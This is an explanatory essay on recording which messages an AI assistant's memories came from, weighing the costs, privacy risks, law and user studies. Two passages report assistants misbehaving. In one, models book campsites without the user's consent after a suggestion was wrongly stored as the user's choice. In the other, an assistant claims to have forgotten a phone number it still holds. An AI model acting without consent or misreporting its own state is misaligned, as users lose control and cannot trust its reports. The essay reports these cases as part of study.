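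Xie, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues adapted methods for compressing the links between web pages to provenance graphs in *Compressing Provenance Graphs* (2011). The adapted methods shrank the graphs by a factor of 2.12 to 2.71, and the researchers' improvements increased this to as much as 3.31. These savings are useful for an archive but hardly matter for 320 kilobytes per user.

Coarser links lose information about which messages support a claim. For example, a system could link claim A, "the user has diabetes", to two chats instead of to m1 and m2, the messages about low-sugar breakfasts and the blood sugar meter. At 20 seconds per message, someone checking a memory with ten linked messages needs about three minutes. If the links lead to ten chats of 20 messages each, the same check takes over an hour. Precise links take up so little space that the storage saved by coarser ones doesn't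 justify the extra time.

### What writing a memory costs

Zep, which links each fact to the original messages, stored a graph of over 600,000 tokens per LoCoMo conversation, according to *Mem0*, a paper by the developers of a competing product. The conversations themselves averaged 26,000 tokens, and Mem0's own memories of each took up 7,000. Zhu and Wu's paper on Agent Zero Memory calls this evaluation independent and reports the Zep figure as the number of tokens needed to ingest a conversation, but the figure measures the size of the stored graph, not the tokens that models processed to build it.

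Newer measurements suggest that ingestion takes even more tokens than the misquoted figure. *MEME* (2026), a benchmark from researchers who sell neither system, reports that Graphiti, Zep's open-source component, used about 1.3 million tokens to process a conversation of roughly 35,000 tokens. At that rate, it would use a little under a million for a conversation of LoCoMo's length. Graphiti answered only 3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so its setup may not have been typical.

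*From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026) reports how many tokens several systems, including Mem0 and MemoryOS, used to build memories from LoCoMo, and *EverMemOS* (2026) reports the same for its own system. If their totals cover all ten conversations, the ratios are as follows.

| System | Tokens processed per token of conversation | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| MD-flat, a single text file that a model edits | 2.7 | *MEME* |
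| Mem0 | 6.6 | *MEME* |
| Mem0 | 6.9 | *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* |
| MemoryOS | 11.5 | *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* |
| EverMemOS | 36 | *EverMemOS* |
| Graphiti | 38 | *MEME* |

The two figures for Mem0 agree well, although the experiments used different models and conversations.

These ratios reflect the work of building and updating the graph, not of recording provenance. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) explains that Zep extracts people and facts from each message, compares them with those already in the graph, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. As the graph grows, there is more to compare, so later messages generally take more computing. The open-source version of Zep took several hours to process LoCoMo and didn't finish LongMemEval, which has over 100 times as much text, within two days. Zep's hosted service may be faster. Adding the message's identifier to a new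 fact is trivial by comparison, because the software already has the identifier when it processes the message.

Lineage affects the cost indirectly, through the number of messages the model reads at a time. A LoCoMo conversation has about 600 messages of 43 tokens each. With 1,000 tokens of instructions, processing the messages one by one takes about 626,000 input tokens. Processing them in groups of 20 takes about 56,000, because the model reads the instructions 30 times instead of 600, but each memory then has 20 possible sources instead of one. *Memory in the LLM Era* recommends grouping messages because it saves many tokens and keeps related messages together.

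The model can narrow the sources down again by naming the ones it used, which might add 50 output tokens to each memory. At $2 per million output tokens, that costs ten cents for 1,000 memories. These would be declared links, so they would have all the weaknesses that citation experiments have found. A separate support check costs more because a model has to read the sources again.

Recording how one fact depends on another can also take more computation. In *MEME*, a user might say that a new diagnosis would mean a different medication, and later report the diagnosis. With GPT-4.1-mini, MD-flat almost never updated the medication. With Claude Opus 4.7, it recorded which fact each conditional value depended on and searched for those notes when something changed. It got 32% of such updates right, and in 60% of the cases where the new value was unknowable, it correctly answered that it was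 unknown. Using Opus cost 23 times as much, but MD-flat processed only 2.5 times as many tokens while writing memories, so most of the increase came from the model's higher price rather than from tracking dependencies.

### What reading a memory costs

Opening a source from the settings page requires no model call, because the software only fetches the message. The cost is higher if the system adds the sources to the prompt for every answer, as MemIR does when it gives the answering model each claim with its evidence. Ten memories with ten sources of 43 tokens each would add 4,300 tokens to each answer's prompt. Mem0's developers report that the memories it retrieves average 1,764 tokens in total, so adding the sources would more than triple this part of the prompt. At $0.25 per million input tokens and 20 answers a day, the added tokens would cost nearly $8 a year per user.

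Longer prompts also slow down answers. *Mem0* reports that a model that read the whole conversation took a median of 9.9 seconds to answer, compared with 1.3 seconds using Zep's memories and 0.7 seconds using Mem0's. Searching Zep's graph took about half a second, and *Memory in the LLM Era* measured nearly the same. Neither test isolated the effect of links, but half a second is a reasonable wait for a system that keeps them.

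### Pricing an influence test

To test the influence of ten sources by ablation, which removes each source in turn to see whether the model still writes the claim, a developer needs ten runs plus one with everything included. Let the prompt contain 3,000 tokens, including all ten sources, and let each run produce 50. *SodaMem* (2026) lists prices per million tokens of $0.25 for input and $2 for output with GPT-5-mini, and $5 and $25 with Claude Opus 4.6. One run then costs

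3,000 × $0.25/1,000,000 + 50 × $2/1,000,000 = $0.00085

with GPT-5-mini, and $0.01625 with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test of one memory | Runs | GPT-5-mini | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support, reading all ten sources together | 1 | $0.0009 | $0.016 |
| Influence, removing one source at a time | 11 | $0.009 | $0.18 |
| The same, with 20 repetitions of each run | 220 | $0.19 | $3.58 |
| Influence, running every subset for Shapley values | 1,024 | $0.87 | $16.64 |

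Auditors need the repetitions if they can't see the model's probabilities and have to count how often the claim reappears. A long prompt also raises the cost. If the background process read 100,000 tokens when it wrote the memory, the eleven runs cost $0.28 with GPT-5-mini and $5.51 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Testing all 1,000 memories of one user costs about $9, and doing so for a billion users costs over $9 billion, even with the short prompt and the cheaper model. Storing the links for the same billion users costs $6,400 a month. List prices overstate what a company pays to run its own model, but not by enough to close that gap. A company could reuse each rerun for every memory written from the same prompt, but with 200 messages in the prompt, it would still need 201 runs where the original process needed one.

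Much smaller differences in computing affect what a company can offer. When OpenAI announced the latest version of ChatGPT's background memory process, it explained that it had to cut the computing needed to serve free users by a factor of about five before it could practically offer them the feature. Routine influence tests would more than reverse that reduction.

### Computing the details on request

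A company can avoid most of this cost by testing only the memories that someone questions. If a user disputes ten of their 1,000 memories, the influence tests cost about 9 cents instead of $9. The runs are independent, so the software can do them at the same time, and the user waits only a little longer than for a single run.

The system still has to log each run when it writes the memory. With factorization, this log is small because the input is mostly messages that the system already stores. The log must also include the text of any older memories in the prompt, as it read at the time, or a later test will use a different input.

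*Temporal Evidence Forests for Long-Horizon Multi-Party Conversational Memory* (2026) provides some evidence that working on request saves money. Its system, T-MEM, organizes the relevant messages only when a question arrives. On 120,000 messages and 745 questions, it cost $44 in total, while systems that used models to build or select memories across the whole collection cost between $47 and $149. The savings depend on how often people ask, since T-MEM repeats this work for each question. People probably ask where a memory came from much less often than they ask the assistant for help, so lineage is a good candidate for this approach.

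Other designs avoid model calls when storing memories. *EdgeMem* (2026) describes a system that indexes the original evidence with ordinary language-processing software. It built its store in 1.8 minutes on a desktop computer, while the systems it was compared with needed between 17 minutes and 10.1 hours of model time. A retrieved passage is easy to trace because it is part of the original evidence. But the model then makes any guesses about the user while answering, so the system has to log the prompt for that answer to trace them.

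For an audit, people's time costs more than either storage or a basic influence test. Rereading ten sources for each of 300 sampled memories, at 20 seconds per source, takes nearly 17 hours, or $500 at an assumed $30 an hour. Testing influence by removing one source at a time costs $3 to $54 for the same 300 memories. An auditor could run these tests first and have people start with the most influential sources, although they would still need to read the others to judge whether they support the memory.

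An influence test needs the model that wrote the memory. If a company waits for a request before running the test, that model may already be retired, and a larger budget can't fix that. Before retiring a model, the company should run the tests for any memories the model wrote that users or auditors are still disputing.

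## Does keeping the lineage protect privacy or harm it?

Links take up so little storage that a company could keep every lineage forever. Whether it should depends mostly on privacy, and there are privacy reasons both to keep links and to delete them.

Keeping the lineage helps protect privacy because, when a user deletes a message, the system can follow links to find and erase everything drawn from it. Searching for similar text instead either misses some of this material or deletes many unrelated facts, as Ohrimenko's tests showed.

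But lineage gives a system a reason to keep a message for as long as the memory drawn from it lasts. Without lineage, the system could discard the message after writing the memory. Lineage also gathers the evidence in one place. A stranger browsing a user's 2,000 messages, which form about two million pairs, would be unlikely to read m1, about low-sugar breakfasts, next to m2, about the blood sugar meter. The lineage of claim A, "the user has diabetes", puts the two side by side and adds a diagnosis. A hacker, or a partner who knows the phone's passcode, could then find all of this without searching through the messages. Wang and colleagues warn that traces can contain credentials, confidential documents and long-term memories, and that provenance systems without privacy controls can themselves become a security risk.

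### Three leaks in the example

Suppose the settings page hides memory A's text behind the words "sensitive memory" but still shows its links to messages m1 and m2. Anyone who opens those messages can guess the hidden text. Hiding the messages too may not help if the links still show chat titles such as "Low-sugar breakfasts" and "Choosing a glucose meter".

The lineage of claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", exposes the user's father. An auditor could infer from B alone only that someone in the household probably has diabetes. Its source, message m3, identifies the father, who may never have used the assistant or heard that it has a memory. The message also reveals something about the user's own risk, because type 2 diabetes runs in families.

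An auditor checking one claim may also read a lot of unrelated material. The chat about the meter, for example, might continue with questions about a divorce. If an auditor samples 300 memories with ten sources each, links to individual messages lead to 3,000 messages, while links to whole chats of 20 messages could lead to 60,000. Some of that context is useful, since the user may mention in the next message that the meter is for a school project, but the auditor rarely needs the whole chat to find that out.

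### Private data, private steps and private structure

Scientific workflows had this problem long before assistants did. *On Provenance and Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2011) discusses a workflow that predicts a patient's illnesses. One step uses the patient's genetic variants and ethnicity to list the disorders they are susceptible to, and the next refines the list using lifestyle, family history and symptoms. The paper distinguishes three kinds of secrets in such workflows, and an assistant's memories have all three.

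| What is private | In the disease workflow | In the memory example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The patient's list of disorders | The text of A or m3 |
| A step | Which disorders follow from which variants and ethnicity | Which claims the model draws from which messages |
| Structure | Whether lifestyle affected the result | The fact that m3 contributed to B |

Private steps have the most precise theory. A step is *Γ-private* if, for every input, the visible records are consistent with at least Γ different outputs. A reader who knows the input then can't guess the output with probability above 1/Γ. *Provenance Views for Module Privacy* (Davidson, Khanna and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a step with two yes/no inputs and three yes/no outputs. Hiding any two of the outputs leaves four possible results for each input. Hiding both inputs leaves only three, because only three different results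 ever occur and the visible records list them all. So hiding all the sources can protect a step less than hiding some of the conclusions.

The owner of the workflow gives each item a weight for how much readers lose if they can't see it, then looks for the set of items to hide that has the lowest total weight. This is computationally hard for large workflows, but a single step often has fewer than ten inputs and outputs, so a computer can try all the combinations.

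The guarantee assumes that readers don't already know how the step behaves. Davidson and colleagues call a step *public* if readers do know, as with a program that only reformats data. Hiding a public step's output doesn't help when its input is visible, because readers can work out the output. Workflows that mix public and private steps are common, according to *A Propagation Model for Provenance Views of Public/Private Workflows* (2012).

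Any adult or language model can guess claim A from m1 and m2. To keep A secret, the system therefore has to hide at least one of the messages as well, and then an auditor can't check A. Better software won't remove this conflict, because the evidence an auditor needs to check A is also enough for a thief to infer it.

Statistical databases often protect people by adding random noise to query results. Davidson and colleagues reject this for provenance, because people use provenance to reproduce results, which requires exact values. A memory system that randomly changed "father" to "sister" in m3 would protect the father a little, but nobody could rely on its records.

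### What hiding part of the graph costs

Davidson and colleagues limit detail instead of adding noise. Each reader gets an *access view*, the most detailed version of the graph they may see. A coarse view shows several steps as one box. When a reader asks which data went into one result of the disease workflow, the coarsest view returns two items and a finer one returns seven.

Hiding a single connection is harder. Suppose m3 contributed to B and also produced claim D, "the user cooks for a relative", and an auditor must not learn about the link from m3 to B. The system could delete that link. The remaining links would all be true, but B would seem to rest only on m1 and m2, so the auditor might reject a well-supported memory.

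The system could also merge m3 and B into one box that the auditor can't open. The links from m1 and m2 would then lead into the box and the link to D would lead out of it, so D would falsely appear to depend on the question about the meter. In the disease workflow, too, deletion hides a harmless connection along with the secret one, and merging creates a connection that never existed.

An auditor can probably cope better with a missing link than with a false one, provided the view includes a note such as "one source hidden". The note reveals a little of the lineage's structure, but without it the auditor would assume the view is complete.

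### What an auditor can check once the source is gone

Suppose B links to m3, but m3 is gone because the user deleted it or it reached the system's time limit. How much an auditor can still verify depends on what the system kept.

| Option | What remains | What an auditor can still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Short quotation | "my father has type 2 diabetes" | Whether these words support B, but not whether the user wrote them |
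| Expiry date | B, perhaps with the result of an earlier check | That a check took place, if the auditor trusts the record |
| Encryption with a deletable key | Unreadable text | That a record existed, but not what it contained |
| Hash | A short digest | Whether a surviving copy matches the original |
| Tombstone | A marker in place of the message | That B had another source, and roughly when it disappeared |
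| Separate views | Only what the other options leave | Nothing more |

**Short quotations** help most while the source still exists, because the auditor can read six words instead of a whole chat. They can mislead if they leave out a qualifier such as "or so my aunt believes". A quotation also copies the most sensitive part of m3, so if the user deletes m3, the system has to delete the quotation too. Quotations therefore limit what auditors read but don't preserve evidence after an erasure.

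**Expiry dates** limit how much a leak can reveal. If someone writes 2,000 messages over two years, a 90-day limit leaves about 250 in storage. But inferred memories can outlive their evidence. A sensible rule would be to let an inferred memory expire once no complete set of sources supports it. A would then disappear with m1 or m2, whichever expired first, while B would last at least as long as m3. A company that wants to keep B longer could have a model check it against m3 before m3 expires and store the verdict, but later auditors would have to trust a checker whose evidence they can't see.

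Ameur and colleagues propose a scheme for derived memories based on encryption with deletable keys. The same kind of encryption can also protect each source record. Deleting a key doesn't work if the backups also contain it, and unencrypted copies, such as a quotation in another record or an auditor's note, stay readable.

A hash can prove that a surviving copy of a message, for example in the user's own data export, is identical to the original. If no copy survives, the hash shows very little. It also protects short messages poorly. An attacker who has the hash of "Which blood sugar meter is easiest to use?" can combine common phrases into ten million likely questions, hash each one and look for a match. An ordinary computer calculates millions of hashes per second, so this takes seconds, and a match reveals the exact words of a message that the company has deleted.

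The remedy is to hash the message m together with a long random key k:

c = H(k ‖ m).

While the key k exists, anyone who has it and a copy of the message m can confirm that they match c. Once the company destroys k, an attacker would have to guess the key as well as the message, and a 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. But an honest auditor with a genuine copy of the message can't confirm the match either. The company could let the user keep k, so that the user decides whether anyone can ever prove what the message was.

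Keyed hashes also solve a problem with tamper-evident logs. Wang and colleagues point out that minimizing a trace conflicts with proving that nobody altered it, because the company may remove exactly what an auditor would check. In the simple log described earlier, each digest depends on the record itself, so deleting a record makes the chain impossible to recompute. The log can use the keyed hash of each record instead:

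hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ), where cᵢ = H(kᵢ ‖ rᵢ).

When a user asks for erasure, the company deletes the record rᵢ and its key kᵢ but keeps cᵢ. An auditor can still verify that nobody has inserted, removed or reordered entries, but can't verify what the erased entry contained.

**Tombstones** are markers that replace deleted records. They let an auditor tell a deliberate deletion from a link lost to a software bug, and they mark memories inferred from the deleted record for rechecking. They can also reveal what the deleted message said. A tombstone attached to the memory "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals" suggests that the missing message was about diabetes, which may be what the user wanted to remove. A tombstone should therefore contain no topic and only a rough date, and the system should delete it when it deletes the memory.

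**Separate views** can meet the different needs of users and auditors. Users should see their own messages in full, because they wrote them and need the context to recognize a mistake. An auditor could start with the claim, its source label and a redacted quotation, then request the full message or its neighbours if necessary, and the company would log each request. For B, the quotation could read "[a relative] has type 2 diabetes", which supports the claim almost as well without identifying the father. This kind of redaction doesn't work for A, because the evidence is the meter and the breakfasts. Separate views also fail if people combine them, a problem that Davidson and colleagues leave for future work. For example, an auditor who sees only the claims could work with one who sees only the sources to match them up.

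### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR doesn't mention lineage, but its general rules limit how long a company can keep it. Article 5 requires data minimization, which means collecting and using only the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and it allows storage in identifiable form only for as long as that purpose requires. The same article requires data to be accurate, so a company could argue that it needs source records to check memories. But recital 64 rules out keeping personal data solely to respond to potential requests, so the chance that a user might ask where A came from is a weak reason to keep m1.

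As long as the user wants their chat history, the company has another reason to store the messages. The conflict starts when the user deletes a chat. Article 17 generally requires a company to erase data on request if it no longer needs them for their original purpose, or if it relied on consent that the user has withdrawn. The exceptions include legal obligations and legal claims, but not a general wish to keep an audit trail. The company would normally also have to erase quotations and logged prompts that contain the deleted message. Keeping a keyed hash whose key has been deleted is much easier to defend than keeping a plain hash, because anyone who guesses the message can check the guess against a plain hash.

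Article 9 prohibits processing health data and other special categories unless an exception applies. For an assistant, the most plausible exception is the user's explicit consent, but the user can't consent on their father's behalf. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so the user is free to write m3, but that exemption doesn't extend to the company that stores it. The father has his own right to erasure, but to use it he would have to know that the record exists, and the company would have to establish that he is the person the user calls "my father".

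These rules may change, because the amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, cover more than the right of access. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, a leaked draft would have narrowed the definition of health data to information that directly reveals someone's health. Claim B and the question about the meter might then have lost their special protection, but the published proposal left that change out.

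On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and allow some use of sensitive data for training AI, with new safeguards (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The agreement didn't change the law, and negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it hadn't done by late October.

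Two proposals matter most for memories. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, one would confirm that companies can develop and operate AI on the basis of their "legitimate interests", without asking for consent. The other would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. *AI*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, argues that the member states' version of the first proposal would make almost any processing lawful if it happens "in the context of AI", and that the safeguards in the text only repeat existing rights. This is the broadest reading of the text, while White describes the changes as clarifications that maintain safeguards.

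If noyb is right, companies could more easily justify keeping ordinary messages as evidence. They would still need an Article 9 exception for a health memory, and an exception designed for sensitive data that end up in training sets doesn't obviously cover a claim an assistant deliberately writes about its user.

### The case for storing no sensitive inferences

A company can avoid most of these problems by never storing inferred memories about sensitive subjects, because it then has no sources to hide and needs no deletable key. This rule would affect many people, since Dash and colleagues found special-category data in the ChatGPT memories of 54% of their participants. Health data was the most common kind, appearing in 61% of the memories that contained special-category data.

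The user would lose little, because they can still state what they want the assistant to remember. "Remember that I need diabetic-friendly recipes" gives the system everything useful in claim B. The lineage of that memory is one message, which the user wrote for this purpose and which doesn't mention the father. The assistant could also ask before saving such a memory.

Some evidence suggests that people want a boundary of this kind. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. The information fell into 15 categories, including some beyond the usual legal lists, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences. Everyone surveyed had already wanted an assistant to forget something, so the survey can't show how common the wish is. Existing temporary chats don't fully meet this need,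 because users have to choose them before the conversation starts and may only realize afterwards that they said too much.

Xu and colleagues also built FENCE, a filter that keeps conversations about the user's chosen categories out of memory. The assistant can still use the information in the current conversation, and the user can make exceptions. The 15 participants in a test described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The sample was small, and every participant had previously wanted an assistant not to retain something.

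A filter on conversations wouldn't reliably stop claim A. Neither m1 nor m2 discloses a diagnosis, so both conversations could pass, and a background process could then combine them. The system also has to check each new claim just before storing it. "The user has diabetes" is easy to recognize as health information, even though its sources looked harmless.

The rule has drawbacks. If the user never states their needs, the assistant will keep suggesting sugary desserts, and forgetting an allergy could be dangerous. Frequent requests for permission would annoy people, and the question "Do you have diabetes?" might upset someone who had only asked about breakfast. A ban on storage also doesn't stop a model from searching old chats and making the same guess while it writes an answer. The company would have to restrict those guesses too, or at least log them. Any filter will miss some claims,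 so the company still needs links to find and delete those.

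## Do people correct memories better when they can see the sources?

Any filter on sensitive inferences will miss some, and any system that makes inferences will sometimes guess wrong, so someone has to notice the bad memories and fix them. Visible sources would help only if people look at them, recognize more of the wrong memories, leave the right ones alone, and don't find the work so tedious that they give up.

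No published experiment appears to have compared showing people an assistant's memories with and without their sources. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it is about trust or satisfaction, which can rise even if people catch no more errors.

### The closest experiment

*Ghost of the past* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tested a browser plug-in called MemoAnalyzer. After the user types a message, the plug-in lists private facts that a model could infer from the conversation and the stored memories. More sensitive facts appear redder, and facts inferred with more confidence appear more opaque. Clicking a fact opens the messages and memories behind it, with the revealing words highlighted, and the user can edit them there.

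Each of 36 participants used three systems over five days: MemoAnalyzer, an imitation of ChatGPT's memory that used an ordinary list, and a chatbot with no memory. They revised stored information more often with MemoAnalyzer than with the imitation. Afterwards, GPT-4o could infer 22.3% fewer private facts from what they had left in MemoAnalyzer than in the imitation.

The sources may have had little to do with the extra revisions. MemoAnalyzer also added alerts, colors and a list of inferences, and it showed the sources only after a click, so the alerts alone could explain the increase. The study also counted revisions, not corrected errors. Participants were trying to protect their privacy, and 26 of the 36 prioritized correct information about themselves, so many of their revisions probably removed true claims. That is good for privacy but doesn't show that anyone got better at finding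 false claims.

MemoAnalyzer found sources by asking the model to name them, so its links to them were declared links. Participants mostly edited the words it highlighted, so they would probably have edited the wrong message if it had highlighted one.

The study by Monteiro and colleagues, which used people's real chat histories, comes closer to showing how people correct errors. Participants opened the evidence behind an inference to tell whether the model had misread the context or made something up, then decided what to correct or restrict. They rated about 16% of the 215 inferences as inaccurate. But every participant had the evidence panel, so the study can't show how many of those errors they would have recognized from the inference alone.

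### Few people look

Before building MemoAnalyzer, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 40 people, 35 of whom had never opened the panel for managing memories. Of the other five, three deleted everything and two kept everything, so none had corrected a memory. The interviews date from 2024, when the feature was new, and more people have probably found the panel since.

A more recent test suggests that memory controls are still hard to find. In their October 2026 study of what AI should forget, Xu and colleagues gave 15 people a mock assistant with 12 saved memories. Each person sent a message with sensitive content, then had to act as if they didn't want the assistant to remember it. Only three found the memory controls by themselves. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the content, and two deleted the conversation.

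Asking the assistant to correct a memory is natural but unreliable. *HEAMS* (2026) tested six memory systems with 100 requests to delete a memory and 164 to change one. Most requests failed, even though the benchmark counted only cases where the agent had shown it could recall the fact. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also points out that a user who asks for confirmation may only be asking the same system that made the claim. One of Xu and colleagues' participants asked the assistant to forget a phone number, then tested it by asking for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember, but the number was still visible in the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

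People rarely open citations. In 2025 the Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults and found that they clicked a link in Google's AI summaries in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. The rate for memories could be higher, because someone who finds a false diagnosis in their own profile has a much stronger reason to click than someone looking up a fact. But people also rarely open privacy notices, which concern their own data. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which none of 120 participants opened a search engine's privacy policy.

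These rates limit how much optional sources can help. If a share *s* of users open them, and opening them raises the chance of catching an error by *d*, the average gain across all users is *s* × *d*. For example, if 5 in 40 people open the sources and their detection rate rises from 40% to 100%, the average rises by only 7.5 percentage points.

### Do users recognize a wrong memory?

A user who doesn't have diabetes can reject the memory "the user has diabetes" without seeing its source. Memories about plans, preferences and decisions are harder to judge because people forget where their ideas came from.

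In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) had 184 people propose 40 short ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the oceans and write a sentence about each one, with a chatbot supplying half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, participants reread the sentences and said where each idea and sentence had come from.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Estimated chance of naming the idea's source correctly |
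|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% |
| Participant | Chatbot | 64% |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79% |
| Chatbot | Participant | 38% |

When participants had put a chatbot's idea into their own words, they identified its source correctly less than half the time, because they usually thought the idea was their own. They also claimed to remember 39% of the solutions they had never seen on topics they had worked on. On average, they overestimated how accurately they could identify the source of ideas by 12 percentage points.

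Memory systems can also record an assistant's suggestion as the user's decision. In an example from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), a user ignores an assistant's suggestion and asks when their passport expires, but LangMem stores the suggestion as the user's choice. A user who finds this memory a week later may well accept it, but the original exchange would show that they never agreed. In another case, an assistant had suggested automatically booking campsites, and the user never accepted. Three models asked for confirmation before booking, but all three booked without asking once the suggestion was in memory.

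Users are also unlikely to remember how most memories came about. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that ChatGPT started 95% of 7,051 memory updates without a command from the user, close to the 96% that Dash and colleagues found in a different sample. Showing the source is therefore likely to help most when users are checking who said something or whether they agreed to it.

### Inspecting and editing a user model

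Computer scientists built user models that people could inspect long before AI assistants had memories. Judy Kay's *um* toolkit, from 1995, stored the evidence for each belief about a user, including whether the user had stated the belief or the program had inferred it. She called such models *scrutable*. Her work shows that a system can keep these records, but it doesn't show how well ordinary people use them to find mistakes.

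The best evidence that seeing the sources helps people correct memories comes from *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015). Participants trained a program to sort messages by topic. One group could see which words led to each decision and change how much those words counted. This group understood the program 52% better than a group that used a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently.

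The result is hard to apply to memories for two reasons. The explanations came directly from the classifier's calculation, so the words shown as important did affect the classification, whereas the source a language model declares for a memory may not have influenced it. Participants could also change the calculation itself, but a user who deletes claim A does not change the process that produced it. The study is more comparable to a design in which the user's correction blocks the inference of A from m1 (low-sugar breakfasts) and m2 (the blood sugar meter).

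*Open learner models* show students a teaching program's estimates of what they know. Students can be wrong about their own knowledge, so some of these programs make a student argue for a change or answer a test question before accepting it. Users can judge most of an assistant's memories about them more reliably than students can judge their own knowledge. But if an assistant stores "the user understands statistics well", a user's direct edit may not make that memory more accurate.

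Modern recommender systems can also describe a person's tastes in plain sentences. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes such profiles, from which a user could remove a wrongly inferred dislike of a film genre. It tests how well the profiles predict ratings, but not whether people edit them correctly.

Advertising profiles are the closest large-scale precedent for inferred memories. Monteiro and colleagues' review of earlier studies reports that people were often surprised by what Google and Facebook had inferred about them, and that seeing the profile helped them question or change entries. In a 2019 Pew survey, 74% of American Facebook users had not known that the site kept a list of their interests and traits. After Pew directed users to their lists, 27% said the list did not describe them accurately. This is good evidence that people recognize errors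 once they see the profile, but the survey didn't test whether seeing the sources helps them recognize more errors.

### More doubt, same behavior

Sources can make people more skeptical without changing what they do. In the *PaperTrail* study (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers edited text that a language model had written about scientific papers. Each did one task with ordinary citations and another with PaperTrail, an interface that breaks the model's answer into separate claims and matches each to evidence in the papers. It also marks unsupported claims and shows what the answer left out.

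The participating researchers trusted the model less after using PaperTrail, but they changed about as much of its text as they did with ordinary citations. They were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen. The study measured how much text they changed, not whether the changes were correct, so PaperTrail may have led to better edits of the same size. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that sources will prompt people to act, since these participants were experts who check evidence as part of their job.

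*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) observed something similar among beginners who made charts with ChatGPT. Several doubted its reliability, yet participants rarely checked its output. Five said that explicit justifications would increase their trust, but these findings don't suggest that justifications would have led them to check more.

### How a source can make claim A look justified

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

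Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe an earlier study with more encouraging results. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources they could verify made them rely less on wrong ones. These results are compatible with the less encouraging ones if people trust an answer more when they see that it has a source, and lose misplaced trust only when they read the source.

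Reading the source may not be enough for an inferred memory. Suppose the settings page shows:

> The user has diabetes.
> Based on: "Which blood sugar meter is easiest to use?"

The quotation is genuine and on the right topic. An auditor who reads it is likely to ask whether the message fits the claim, and it does. It would be more useful to ask who else might need a meter, but nothing on the screen prompts that question, and message m3, about the father's diabetes, isn't among the sources. The quotation gives the auditor a reason to believe a claim they might otherwise have been unsure about.

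Users know whether they have diabetes, so this example would not fool them. But the assistant could also infer from the same two messages that the user is anxious about their health. Users may find that harder to deny, especially when it appears next to their own messages, and may conclude that the assistant has noticed something they had missed. When one participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues saw an inference that she might be socially isolated, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." The inference may have been correct, but a false one could produce the same reaction.

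A better display would state the guess: "You asked about a blood sugar meter. The assistant assumed that it was for you." The user or auditor could then see which step to doubt. The system could also search for messages that offer another explanation and show them beside the sources. A search for "diabetes" would find m3. Such a search can miss messages too, so the page should not present an empty result as confirmation that the guess is right.

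### Leaving correct memories alone

Sources can also lead people to delete correct memories. If claim B, "the household needs diabetic-friendly meals", links only to the question about the meter, it looks like another bad guess. Incomplete links like those Liu and Zhao found could therefore lead a careful user to delete many correct memories.

Correct memories usually outnumber wrong ones, so a small rise in the share of correct memories that users mistakenly edit can outweigh a large rise in the share of errors they catch. Suppose a user has 90 correct memories and 10 wrong ones, and that showing sources raises the share of errors the user catches from 40% to 55% but also raises the share of correct memories they delete from 2% to 4%. On average, the user would catch 1.5 more errors but delete 1.8 more correct memories.

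| | Without sources | With sources | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong memories removed | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Correct memories removed | 1.8 | 3.6 | +1.8 |

The user removes more errors, but the extra good memories they lose slightly outnumber the extra errors they remove. That may still be worthwhile if the errors are invented diagnoses and the lost memories are about favorite bands. The MemoAnalyzer study reported only the number of edits, which isn't enough to determine whether its users ended up better off.

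### Effort

In the MemoAnalyzer study, people spent an average of 30 seconds managing their privacy with the plug-in and 24 seconds with the ordinary list, but total time on the task did not differ significantly. This suggests that optional sources needn't slow people down much. However, participants dealt with only a few fresh items at a time, so the result may not apply to someone reviewing 1,000 memories with ten sources each.

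FENCE, a filter by Xu and colleagues, gives users fewer memories to review. It made the system's memory decisions easier to understand, raising the median rating from 3.5 to 4.5 on a five-point scale. Mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale, but with only 15 participants this drop could be due to chance. Participants did less monitoring but had to choose categories and decide on exceptions.

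The effort users put into correcting memories also depends on whether the corrections last. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people a companion app for 14 days, and some found that it forgot their corrections. Users who have to repeat a correction have less reason to check that memory's sources again.

### Where and when to show sources

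| Interface | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sources next to an answer that uses the memory | The user sees the error when it matters | Memories that the assistant hasn't used stay hidden |
| Sources on a settings page | The user can compare related memories | Few people open the page |
| Separate marks for stated and inferred memories | The user knows what to check first without a click | A wrong mark hides a guess |
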